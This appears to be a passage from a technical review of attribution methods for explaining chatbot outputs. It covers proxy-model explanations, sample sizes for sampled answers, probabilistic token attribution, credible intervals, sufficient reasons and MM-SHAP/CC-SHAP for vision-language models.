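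To compare methods, Butler and colleagues used each explanation to predict the model's output f(S) when only a random set of units S remained:

R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

Here f̂(S) is the prediction and f̄ is the average output. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more accurate on average than a LASSO regression, the kind of model that ContextCite fits. The ProxySPEX paper also reports that SHAP scored below zero in the earlier work, which is worse than always predicting the average.

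On a classifier that adds up single words, exact Shapley values would score 1 on this test. The poor result therefore comes partly from interactions, which the classifier does not have, and partly from the test itself. Random masking removes about half of the units, while Kernel SHAP gives most weight to texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty. Neither problem would have shown up in a test on the simple classifier.

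Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In the usual trolley problem, a person can pull a lever to divert a trolley that is about to kill five people. The researchers changed the puzzle so that the trolley is already heading away from the five, and pulling the lever would only risk straining a muscle. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two uses of "trolley", while SPEX attributed it to those two words, "pulling" and "lever" as a group. The researchers suggested that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is reasonable, but the SPEX result does not establish it. A further test could replace the trolley and lever with an unfamiliar machine and check whether the error disappears.

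### Prompts with pieces missing

All these methods study the original prompt by altering it, and some of the altered prompts are unlike anything a user would send. SPEX and ProxySPEX replace words with a mask symbol. Small models such as DistilBERT were trained on text full of that symbol, and the Steerling model of Madsen and colleagues learned to treat it as missing information. An ordinary chat model learned to predict the next token of complete text, so it may react to the symbol itself instead of treating it as a missing word.

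ContextCite deletes whole sentences, which leaves readable text. But it deletes half of them on average, so its scores for a 98-sentence document describe each sentence's effect in versions about 49 sentences long. C-LIME stays closer to the original by removing only a few units at a time.

The two approaches can give different results even when every altered prompt reads well. Suppose two sentences state the same price, and the log-odds of the chatbot's answer fall by 4 only when both are missing. Removing one sentence at a time gives each a score of zero, which might suggest that the price came from memory. When half the sentences are missing, removing one of the two lowers the log-odds whenever the other is also gone, so a regression without a penalty gives each a score of 2. The scores of zero correctly predict the effect of removing either sentence alone, but the scores of 2 are more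 useful for finding where the chatbot could have read the price.

### Access and cost

The table compares the methods for a prompt of 100 units.

| Method | Access to the model | Calls per explanation | Finds groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | probability of a supplied answer | 32 to 256 | no |
| MExGen with C-LIME | text alone, or probabilities | about 1,000 | no |
| SPEX | a score for each altered prompt, usually a probability | about 20,000 | yes |
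| ProxySPEX | same as SPEX | about 1,300 to 5,300 | yes |
| AttnLRP | weights and internal activity | one run forwards and one backwards | no |

AttnLRP takes by far the least computation, but Arras and colleagues used it to explain the choice between two forms of a single verb. Explaining a 200-token answer would take 200 such explanations or a rule for combining them. AttnLRP also requires access to the model's weights, which companies do not release for most commercial chatbots. Researchers are still reducing the number of model calls that the other methods require. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few calls are enough to estimate the effect of removing each unit, with a guarantee that holds for all units at once.

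### Explaining a cheaper model instead

Another way to save money is to explain a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* with 12 models, from a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o, using LIME and Kernel SHAP with 1,000 altered inputs per explanation. Explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers this way takes 50,000 calls, which they priced at over $100.

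They treated each explanation as a surrogate and measured how often it correctly predicted the expensive model's answer to an altered input. The table gives this fidelity for LIME explanations, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen as the expensive model, on multiple-choice computer science questions from the MMLU benchmark.

| Model that LIME explained | All questions | Only questions where its answer matched the 32B model's |
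|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B itself | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 61.5% | 78.5% |

Across all questions, the 14B model's explanations had 92 per cent of the fidelity of the 32B model's own, and the 0.5B model's had 69 per cent. Much of the 0.5B model's shortfall came from questions it answered differently from the 32B model. When their answers matched, the 0.5B model's explanations reached 88 per cent of the 32B model's overall fidelity.

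Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore made agreement a condition of use. For each input, they compare the two models' answers and, if these differ, pay to explain the expensive model directly. Before relying on a proxy for a task at all, they also test it on a sample of inputs where the answers match. For each input i they calculate

dᵢ = q_proxy − 0.9 × q_own

where q_proxy is the fidelity of the proxy's explanation and q_own is that of the expensive model's own. After each new input they calculate a 99 per cent confidence interval for the average difference:

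d̄ ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of inputs so far, and t is about 2.7 when n is 50. The proxy passes once the whole interval is above zero and fails once the whole interval is below zero. It also fails if neither has happened after 50 inputs.

For the 14B model in the table, the average difference would be about 0.841 − 0.9 × 0.889, or 0.041. If the standard deviation were 0.10, the interval after 50 questions would run from 0.003 to 0.079, and the model would just pass. The 0.5B model has an average difference of about −0.015, so it should not pass. Checking the interval after every input makes a false pass more likely than the 99 per cent confidence level suggests, but in practice an average of 98.9 per cent of the proxies that passed did meet the standard. With LIME, the test rejected about a fifth of the suitable proxies on two of the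 three main tasks.

### How well would a constant guess do?

The main result is that proxy explanations were over 90 per cent as faithful as the expensive model's own. This is less surprising because the screening test is designed to reject proxies below 90 per cent. A more serious problem is that an explanation with no information about individual words could also score well.

Predicting that the expensive model always keeps its original answer is a better baseline than random guessing, which is right 25 per cent of the time with four options. Models often keep their answer when a prompt loses a few words, and the agreement condition ensures that the proxy starts from the same answer. The MMLU tables compare the models' explanations only with one another, so this baseline would have to be calculated from the outputs that the researchers released. If the 32B model kept its answer 75 per cent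 of the time (an invented figure), its own explanations would beat the baseline by 13.9 percentage points. On the questions with matching answers, the 14B model's explanations would beat it by 9.1 points, or 65 per cent as much, and the 0.5B model's by 3.5 points, or 25 per cent as much.

In the published sentiment results, explanations of the 0.5B model predicted its own labels about 99 per cent of the time but the 14B model's labels only 18 per cent of the time, with both LIME and Kernel SHAP. The most likely reason is that the 0.5B model gave nearly every altered sentence the same label. If so, always guessing the other of the two labels would match the 14B model about 82 per cent of the time.

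With Kernel SHAP, the 14B model's own explanations were right 84.8 per cent of the time and the 3B model's were right 81.1 per cent of the time. The 3B model's explanations were therefore 96 per cent as faithful as the 14B model's own, well above the 90 per cent standard, but they did no better than a constant guess. These figures cover all the sentences. Counting only cases where the models agree would probably raise the constant guess's score too, because altered versions of a sentence tend to keep its label.

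The LIME results are more encouraging. The 14B target's own explanations scored 92.2 per cent and the 3B proxy's scored 89.3 per cent. The proxy's score was 97 per cent of the target's, but its improvement over the constant guess was about 72 per cent of the target's. Anyone using the screening test should apply the 90 per cent standard to the improvements rather than the raw scores.

Two practical experiments included a random baseline. In the first, Liu, Yu and colleagues removed as many worked examples as possible from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90 per cent of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 46 per cent of the examples in random order, 55 per cent when guided by proxy explanations and 60 per cent when guided by GPT-4o's own. The proxy explanations therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement over random order that GPT-4o's own explanations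 did.

In the second, they added harmful examples until GPT-4o's accuracy on sentiment fell below 80 per cent. Accuracy recovered to 94.0 per cent when they removed the examples flagged by proxy explanations, 94.2 per cent when they used GPT-4o's own explanations, and 87.1 per cent when they removed examples at random. A proxy seems good enough to find harmful examples in a prompt, even if its finer rankings are less reliable.

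### What the saving depends on

The reported cost of about 11 per cent is a best case, for GPT-4o with proxies running on the researchers' own computers. On MMLU the cost was about 18 per cent, and it averaged 29 per cent with proxies that ran through a paid API. The user must pay the full price for questions on which the two models disagree, so if they disagree on 15 per cent of questions, the cost can't fall below 15 per cent. Liu, Yu and colleagues expect small models to be worse proxies on problems that demand difficult reasoning, which is where the leading chatbots of late 2026 differ most from a model that runs on a home computer.

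Their evidence on written answers is limited to very short ones. They instructed the models to answer factual questions in ten words or fewer, cut the answers off at 20 tokens and scored them by similarity of meaning. The agreement check is also harder to apply to longer answers than to multiple-choice ones, because two models will almost never write the same paragraph and the user has to decide which differences matter. If two chatbots both call the hotel review fake but give different reasons, the cheaper one might serve as a proxy for explaining the verdict but not the reasons.

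## Allowing for randomness: probabilistic explanations

A chatbot that samples its answers can give different verdicts on the same prompt. If a user deletes a sentence from the hotel review and the verdict changes from "fake" to "genuine", the deletion may not have caused the change.

Asking the chatbot the same question repeatedly reduces uncertainty about its answer. The explainer's estimate is also uncertain, because the explainer tries only some of the possible altered prompts. A margin of error on each score can show this. Two explanations may also fit all the results equally well. The researcher then needs a new test for which they predict different results, because repeating the same test does not help.

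### How many answers it takes to see an effect

Suppose the chatbot calls the full review fake 70 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of the time once a sentence is deleted. A user who asks once before the deletion and once after will see two different verdicts with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. If the deletion had no effect, the probability would still be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A changed verdict is therefore almost no evidence that the sentence mattered. Tests of a chatbot's stated reasons often rely on whether an answer changes, so the same noise affects them.

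The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each prompt is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5 per cent, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 70 and 60 per cent, n is about 353, so establishing the effect of one sentence takes about 706 answers. If the deletion lowered the rate to 30 per cent, 21 answers from each prompt would be enough.

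Testing many sentences makes a false alarm more likely. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) suggests dividing the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests and collecting more answers to compensate. For a prompt of 40 sentences, n rises to about 745 answers per prompt, so the original prompt and 40 altered ones would take about 30,500 calls. Deleting half the sentences at random each time, as ContextCite does, takes far fewer calls because every answer helps to estimate the effect of every sentence. If the effects were the same size and added up, about 1,500 answers would cover all 40 sentences.

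Rauba and colleagues also designed a test for whole answers, which needs only the text. They collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one, and measure how similar in meaning the answers are in pairs. If the alteration had no effect, answers to the original prompt should resemble answers to the altered prompt about as much as they resemble each other. To see how large a difference chance can produce, the researchers shuffle all 2k answers into two new groups and recalculate the difference, B times in all:

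p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) / (1 + B)

Suppose the chatbot answers "fake" all four times before the alteration and "genuine" all four times after it. There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the verdicts completely, so p is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three answers to each prompt there are only 20 ways, so p is 2/20, or 0.10, and even a complete reversal fails the usual 5 per cent standard.

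In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles, such as comedian, to change them. GPT-4's answers shifted significantly for two of the other roles and none of the medical ones, while Gemma-2-9B's shifted significantly for three medical roles and none of the others. Across nine models, 18 of the 72 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance would produce about four. The researchers concluded that smaller models are less robust, but Llama-3.1-8B followed the expected pattern as closely as GPT-3.5 did.

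A non-significant result does not show that a sentence is irrelevant. The researchers found changes harder to detect in longer prompts, and the significance levels also depended on which tool converted the answers to numbers for comparison.

### Why lowering the temperature does not solve the problem

Setting the temperature to zero removes the noise, because the model then always takes the most probable token, but the experiment no longer describes the chatbot that people use. The deletion that lowered the rate of "fake" verdicts from 70 to 60 per cent would appear to have no effect, because the chatbot would call the review fake every time in both cases. A deletion that lowered the rate from 51 to 49 per cent would reverse the verdict every time.

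Users may not be able to set the temperature anyway. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores any temperature setting.

### Shapley values that do not add up

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) showed in *llmSHAP* that when answers are random, Shapley values need not add up to the difference between the score for the whole prompt and the score for an empty one. This is because the calculation uses the score for the same subset of the prompt several times, and these uses cancel out only if the score is the same each time.

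Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B, and the answer "fake" scores 1 and "genuine" scores 0. The chatbot always answers "fake" when given both sentences, always answers "genuine" when given only B or an empty prompt, and answers "fake" half the time when given only A. Calculating the Shapley values uses the score for A alone twice, once for each sentence's value.

| Answers to A alone | Score for A | Score for B | Total |
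|---|---|---|---|
| "fake", then "genuine" | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "genuine", then "fake" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "fake", stored and reused | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "genuine", stored and reused | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| average of many answers, stored and reused | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Storing each answer gives the correct total of 1 and, for ten features, cuts the number of calls from 10,240 to 1,024. But a single random answer then decides whether B gets half the credit or none, and the result doesn't show this. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make a chatbot look less random than it is. They also point out that averaging repeated answers makes the scores more stable but does not guarantee the correct total if the explainer collects a new average each time. Storing the averages gives both stable scores and the correct total, but with 20 answers per subset, ten features need 20,480 calls.

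The researchers tested several versions on gpt-4.1-mini, asking it to name a disease from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms. They judged the faster versions by their agreement with Shapley values computed from fresh answers. Those values were themselves noisy, which probably caused some of the disagreement.

### Scoring a token by averaging over its alternatives

If the explainer can read the model's token probabilities, it can obtain the 70 per cent directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of answers. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, built an attribution score on this basis. For a prompt p, a response r and the token pᵢ at position i, it is

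Aᵢ = ln [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with pᵢ unknown) ]

The position stays in the prompt, but its content is unknown. A language model cannot supply the lower probability directly because it needs some token in every position. The researchers therefore take an average over every token w that could stand there:

P(r | p with pᵢ unknown) = Σ_w P(r | p with w at i) × B(w)

The weight B(w) is the probability of w given the rest of the prompt. The model gives the probability of w from the text before it, and Bayes' rule adds the evidence from the text after it:

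B(w) = P(w | before) × P(after | before, w) / Σ_v P(v | before) × P(after | before, v)

Here v also runs over every possible token, so the weights add up to 1. Unlike deletion, this method leaves no gap in the sentence, and it gives little weight to replacements that would make the prompt strange.

This example of the calculation uses an invented model in which each word depends only on the one before it. After "not", the next word is "good" with probability 0.8 and "bad" with probability 0.2. The next word is "refund" with probability 0.1 after "good" and 0.7 after "bad". The prompt is "not bad" and the response is "refund".

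No text follows "bad" in the prompt, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, and "bad" scores ln(0.7/0.22) = 1.16. "Refund" is therefore about 3.2 times as likely as it would be if the second word were unknown.

To score "not", suppose that the first word is equally likely to be "not" or "very", and that "bad" follows "very" with probability 0.6. Because "bad" did follow, Bayes' rule gives "not" a weight of 0.25 and "very" a weight of 0.75. But "refund" has a probability of 0.7 after "bad" whichever word came first, so the weighted average is also 0.7, and "not" scores ln(0.7/0.7) = 0.

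That score is faithful to this model, which cannot use "not" once it has reached "bad", but it would mislead anyone who applied it to a chatbot that reads both words. Suppose a chatbot gives "refund" a probability of 0.1 after "not bad" and 0.9 after "very bad", with the same weights. The average is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.7, as before, but "not" now scores ln(0.1/0.7) = −1.95. Counting word pairs in this chatbot's text would still put "refund" at 0.7 after "bad", so a 2-gram surrogate could match those counts perfectly without showing the effect of "not".

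### What negative and near-zero scores mean

A negative score means the response is less likely with the actual token than with its average replacement. In the simple model, if the prompt is "not good" and the response is still "refund", "good" scores ln(0.1/0.22) = −0.79.

A score near zero is ambiguous. If "bad" followed "not" 99 per cent of the time, the average would be 0.694 and "bad" would score only 0.01. The model would depend on "bad" as much as before, but the word would add almost nothing to what "not" had already implied. Shilpika and colleagues therefore also calculate the entropy of each position, which measures how uncertain the token is given the rest of the prompt:

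S = −Σ_w B(w) ln B(w)

Entropy is zero when only one token is possible in the position and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example, the entropy is 0.06 for "bad", which has a probability of 99 per cent, and 0.56 for "not". When a token has a low score, low entropy means that the rest of the prompt already implied it, while high entropy means that many tokens could have appeared there and the choice made little difference to the response.

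The researchers calculate a second entropy that also takes the response into account. In the original example, seeing "refund" raises the probability of "bad" from 0.20 to 0.64, and the entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.66. In their experiments, however, adding the response almost always lowered the entropy. They also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the probabilities moved. It is zero if nothing changed and 0.40 in the refund example.

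### The test on small models

Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on seven prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, most with about 1 billion. For each prompt and model, they explained both the response the model gave when it always took the most probable token and the most frequent of 500 sampled responses. The score therefore explains a particular response, not the whole range of responses a user might get.

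On six of the models, they compared it with five other methods, including LIME, using four common faithfulness tests. It usually scored best or close to best. However, the deletion test replaced tokens instead of removing them, and replacement is the kind of change the score is based on. Also, none of the prompts had a known correct attribution.

A more direct check was to replace each token with likely alternatives and let the model respond again. The model repeated its original response less often when the replaced token had a high score than when its score was near zero, so the scores did reflect how the models behaved.

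In one practical example, Llama 3.2 1B received a passage about the Cassini space probe and a question about its launch date, and gave a rambling response. Part of the word "Passage", which labelled the text, had a negative score, and the model favoured a token from "Sentence" in its place. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered coherently, and the nonsense label "Passentence" worked just as well. The score identified a part of the prompt that the response was sensitive to, but it did not predict the improvement, because a negative score means that likely replacements make the original response, here the rambling one, more probable on average.

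### What the score needs from a chatbot

The calculation covers the whole vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt requires two million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most probable replacements, but they have not yet tested how much accuracy this would lose.

Access to the probabilities is a bigger obstacle. The researchers note that they are easy to get from a model running on one's own computer, but not through a chatbot or a company's API. An error message quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* rejects requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models in the GPT-5 series, although one developer got some from GPT-5.1. A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The score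 also needs probabilities for the user's words, not only for the response.

The weights also depend on the model being good at predicting what a user might have typed, but post-training mainly teaches a chatbot to write answers. Its estimates of the alternatives to a user's word may therefore be poor, and the test on eight small models does not show how much this matters.

### Margins of error on an attribution

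LIME estimates its scores from a limited number of altered inputs, so a second run gives somewhat different scores. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which return the usual scores with a credible interval around each. A 95 per cent credible interval contains the score with 95 per cent probability, provided the method's assumptions hold.

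The methods treat each output as a weighted sum of the features plus a random error. They start with almost no assumption about the weights and narrow the range of likely values for each weight as they process more outputs. In an example using records of criminal defendants, the ranges overlapped after 100 altered inputs, so no feature was clearly the most important. After 2,000, the ranges were narrower and being female clearly mattered most.

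A large remaining error is a separate warning that a weighted sum describes the model poorly near that input. Enough altered inputs will shrink every interval towards zero width, but this error will stay large.

Slack and colleagues also worked out how many more altered inputs a user needs. After an initial S inputs, the number is

G = 4s² / [ π̄ × (W / z)² ] − S

where s² is the average squared error, π̄ is the average weight LIME gives the inputs for closeness to the original, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. W is the distance the user will accept between the score and either end of the interval. Suppose that S is 200, s² is 0.05, π̄ is 0.5 and W is 0.05. The total is then about 615, so the user needs 415 more. Halving W quadruples the total.

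That calculation assumes a model with a fixed output for each input. If a chatbot's verdict is sampled and scores 1 in 70 per cent of samples and 0 in the rest, its randomness adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to s². This raises s² to 0.26 and the total from about 615 to about 3,200. If the explainer stores one answer to each altered prompt and reuses it, instead of collecting a fresh answer each time, the interval will miss this noise and be too narrow.

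Slack and colleagues reduce the number of calls by choosing altered inputs whose outputs the current explanation predicts least confidently. On photographs of French bulldogs, the explanations stabilized within a few hundred calls, while random choices took more than 1,000. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) also tests CXPlain, an alternative that trains a separate model to produce the attributions and finds the intervals by resampling its data.

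Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by calculating them from 100 altered inputs and checking how often they contained the score calculated from 10,000. Ideally, they would contain it 95 per cent of the time. Across data sets, the rate ranged from 91 to 97 per cent for BayesLIME and from 88 to 98 per cent for BayesSHAP. The data were tables and images, so the result is only indirect evidence about text.

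The intervals also describe only what LIME or SHAP would return with unlimited samples. In the review classifier, for example, the sign of LIME's score for "great" depends on the bandwidth, so a user could get a narrow interval around either the negative score or the positive one, and neither interval would contain the other score. A researcher can see why the scores differ when the model is transparent, but with a chatbot they could easily mistake a narrow interval for evidence that the explanation is right.

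### Explanations that hold with a stated probability

A ranked list does not show how many of its entries are enough to produce the verdict. A sufficient reason does. It is a set of features that guarantees the output, whatever happens to the rest of the input. A probabilistic sufficient reason relaxes the guarantee to a stated probability δ:

P( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

Here x is the original input, S is the set of features, f is the model, and z is a random input that matches x on the features in S.

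The invented review classifier called the review fake because its log-odds were 0.5, above zero. Suppose "Chicago" stays in the review while four units can each be present or absent: "floor", "my husband", "great" and "location". If a coin toss decides whether each unit is present, there are 16 equally likely versions, and the classifier calls 13 of them fake. "Chicago" alone is therefore a sufficient reason at δ = 0.8. The table also gives the result if "floor" appears in 10 per cent of reviews, "my husband" in 5 per cent, and "great" and "location" in half each.

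| Kept in place | Probability of "fake" with coin tosses | Probability of "fake" with those frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| "Chicago" | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| "Chicago", "floor" | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| "Chicago", "my husband" | 1 | 1 |

The probability means little unless the explanation also states how the rest of the input varies. Another difficulty is that adding a feature can lower the probability, as "floor" does in the table. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that when this can happen, finding a set with no unnecessary features is NP-hard even for a decision tree, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case.

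Accepting a little uncertainty can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a linear model with 1,000 features, all present. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the total must reach 1,250. To guarantee the output, an explanation needs the first feature and any 250 others. If a coin toss decides whether each of the other features is present, the first feature alone is enough with a probability above 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 will be present.

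Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that, for a linear model with coin-toss features, adding features in order of how much they support the output finds the smallest explanation. This can be done quickly if the user accepts a probability slightly different from the one requested. For neural networks, earlier work proved that no fast method can reliably come close to the smallest set, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee of a shortest explanation therefore does not carry over from the review classifier to a chatbot.

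Bassan and colleagues found one exception. If a researcher asks which features matter on average across a fixed data set, adding a feature never lowers the probability. A fast search for a set with no unnecessary features then works even for neural networks. This approach suits a chatbot that processes forms with the same fields every time, but not open conversation, which has no fixed list of features. It also does not explain individual answers.

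Checking one proposed explanation is much easier than finding the shortest. The researcher keeps the chosen features, varies the rest and counts how often the output stays the same. To be within t of the true probability, with a risk of error no greater than γ, the number of samples needed is at most

M = ln(2/γ) / (2t²)

For t = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, M is 738. A researcher could use this to test whether the sentence "Everything was perfect and the staff were amazing" is enough to make a chatbot call a review fake. Another language model would have to write realistic versions of the rest of the review, and the result would depend on what it wrote.

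When a chatbot samples its answers, its own rate on the full prompt is a better benchmark for an explanation than a fixed target. If it calls the complete review fake only 70 per cent of the time, even keeping the whole prompt gives a probability of 0.70, so a target of 0.95 makes no sense. If the sentence of praise alone leads the chatbot to say "fake" 66 per cent of the time, that sentence accounts for most of the verdict, though the sample is too small to show that 66 differs from 70.

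### Choosing between explanations that fit

Suppose a chatbot tends to label reviews fake when they praise a Chicago hotel without giving details. The vague praise might make that verdict more likely, or the mention of Chicago might. Both explanations fit the verdicts on the original reviews, however many times the researcher repeats the test. To separate them, the researcher can delete the praise but leave "Chicago" in place.

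Galitsky (2026), in *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, compares rival explanations by their total length in bits:

cost = L(H) + L(O | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state explanation H. L(O | H) is −log₂ P(O | H), which is small when H makes the observations O likely. We choose the explanation with the lowest total, L(H) + L(O | H), so a more complicated explanation is chosen only if it reduces L(O | H) by more than the bits it adds to L(H).

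Suppose the praise explanation takes 12 bits to state and predicts that 80 per cent of answers will be "genuine" after the deletion, while the Chicago explanation takes 8 bits and predicts 30 per cent. If four of five answers are "genuine", the totals are practically tied, at 15.6 bits for praise and 15.5 for Chicago. If eight of ten are "genuine", the praise total is clearly lower, at 19.2 bits against 22.9. Repeated runs help here because the explanations now predict different results.

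Galitsky's own purpose was to catch false explanations of facts in a chatbot's answers. In one example, a model's output is that cold water causes gout attacks because uric acid crystallises in the cold. This explanation is simple and convincing but wrong. The method searches for rival explanations and rejects the original if a rival has a lower cost.

Applying this method to a chatbot's own behaviour requires a different way to set L(H), the length of an explanation. Galitsky estimates it from how often the explanation's ideas occur together on the web. An explanation built from familiar ideas is therefore given a short length, whether or not the chatbot relied on them, so the method would favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. In the example, the four-bit difference is equivalent to odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the Chicago explanation before the experiment begins. A researcher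 should therefore check whether the preferred explanation changes when both start with the same length.

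## Explaining answers that draw on images as well as text

Vision-language models accept both images and text. Suppose a user sends a chatbot of this kind a photograph of a hotel and the hotel's written description, and asks whether there is a pool. If the chatbot answers "yes", the answer could have come from the description, the photograph or both, but a ranked list of n-grams can show only the description's influence.

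### Why a photograph has no n-grams

The word "pool" is the same unit in every description, so the review classifier could give it the same weight everywhere. A photograph has no such units. Explainers usually cut it into a grid of patches, but the top left patch may show sky in one photograph and a lamp in the next, and a single pool may cover six patches.

Researchers are also free to choose the size of the grid. In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) used more and smaller patches when the text was longer, so that text and image had similar numbers of units. Most of their samples had 16 patches, but in their later work on models that write answers, they used 36 because the prompts were longer.

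Another problem with hiding a patch is that the model may react to what replaces it, such as the black square left when Parcalabescu and Frank set the patch's pixels to zero. One safeguard is to hide random regions as a comparison. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports such a test on V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large pictures. The model answered 83.8 per cent correctly with the whole picture, 77.7 per cent with random regions hidden, and 36.5 per cent with the same number of regions hidden where its attention was strongest. General damage to the picture therefore explains little of the larger fall. The test is still coarse, because hiding the object a question asks about makes the question unanswerable even if the attention map ranks the other regions badly.

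A map can also pick out important regions without indicating whether the answer is correct. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied three families of open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Hiding the top 30 per cent of image patches lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so the models did use them. But there was almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct.

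### Measuring how much the image contributed

The simplest measure of an image's contribution is the model's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. Parcalabescu and Frank pointed out that this difference can be zero even when the model uses the image. For example, a model that misreads a picture is wrong in both cases. A model that correctly says a caption about a cat doesn't match a photograph of a dog will probably give the same answer without the photograph.

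Their own measure, MM-SHAP, uses the model's output score and ignores whether the answer is right. It calculates a Shapley value φ for every text token and every patch, then adds up the sizes without their signs:

Φ_T = Σ |φⱼ| over the text tokens

Φ_I = Σ |φⱼ| over the patches

image share = Φ_I / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

The table applies this to three invented models that answer the question about the pool. It treats the description as one unit and splits the photograph into two halves. The score is the log-odds of "yes", which are 4 for every model, with or without the photograph.

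| How the invented model works | Description | Left half | Right half | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 4 if it has the description, the left half or both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Scores 4 if it has the description and ignores the photograph | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Adds 4 for the description and 2 for the left half, subtracts 2 for the right half | 4 | 2 | −2 | 50% |

Removing the photograph changes nothing in any of the three cases, so that test does not distinguish the models. MM-SHAP separates the first model, which could have answered from the photograph alone, from the second, which could not. One weakness of MM-SHAP is that the image share depends on the grid as well as on the model. If the explainer had treated the photograph as a single patch in the third case, the two halves would have cancelled and the image share would have been 0 instead of 50 per cent.

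In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank extended the measure to models that write answers. Each input unit now has a separate Shapley value for every token of the answer. The researchers rescale these values so that their sizes add up to 1 for each output token, then average over all T output tokens:

φⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ [ φⱼᵗ / Σᵢ |φᵢᵗ| ]

Every output token counts equally, so "the" influences the result as much as "pool" does.

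In tests of four open models with 7 billion parameters each, text accounted for 85 to 97 per cent of the contributions to the answer on free-form questions about photographs. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models neglect the photographs, because the text includes the question, and without the question a model has little reason to give any particular answer, whatever the photograph shows.

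### Comparing an answer with its explanation

The same study used a measure called CC-SHAP to check whether a model uses its input in the same way when it answers and when it explains. CC-SHAP calculates how much each input unit contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. The score is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If a chatbot's "yes" depended on the hotel's description, but its explanation about "blue water behind the lobby" depended mostly on the photograph, the score would be low.

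On multiple-choice tests of matching pictures with captions, three of the four models had negative scores, and only the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive ones. Two of the other three scored above zero on free-form questions, so the result depended on the type of task. In all four models, the image contributed more to explanations than to answers. The text's share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations, and the drop was larger for step-by-step reasoning than for reasons given after the answer.

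Parcalabescu and Frank treat this shift as a sign of inconsistency, and ask why a model would use the image to explain a decision it made largely without it. The shift can also have an innocent cause, since describing a pool takes more detail from a photograph than confirming that one exists. A low CC-SHAP score therefore warrants a closer look, and a high score does not prove that an explanation is faithful. The researchers call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency, and note that such measures give limited insight into a model's internal workings.

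Tests that edit the input were even harder to interpret on free-form answers, where they tended to score a model at either 0 or 100 per cent. In one case, inserting "trial and error" changed a model's answer about a horse's location from "on the sidewalk" to "city intersection". The second answer was more accurate, but it was unclear whether it counted as a different answer.

### Whether visual reasoning is true, and whether the answer depends on it

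Many newer models write out reasoning about a picture before they answer. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) distinguishes perceptual faithfulness, which requires the reasoning to match the picture, from behavioural faithfulness, which requires it to match how the model reached its answer. Only behavioural faithfulness is faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

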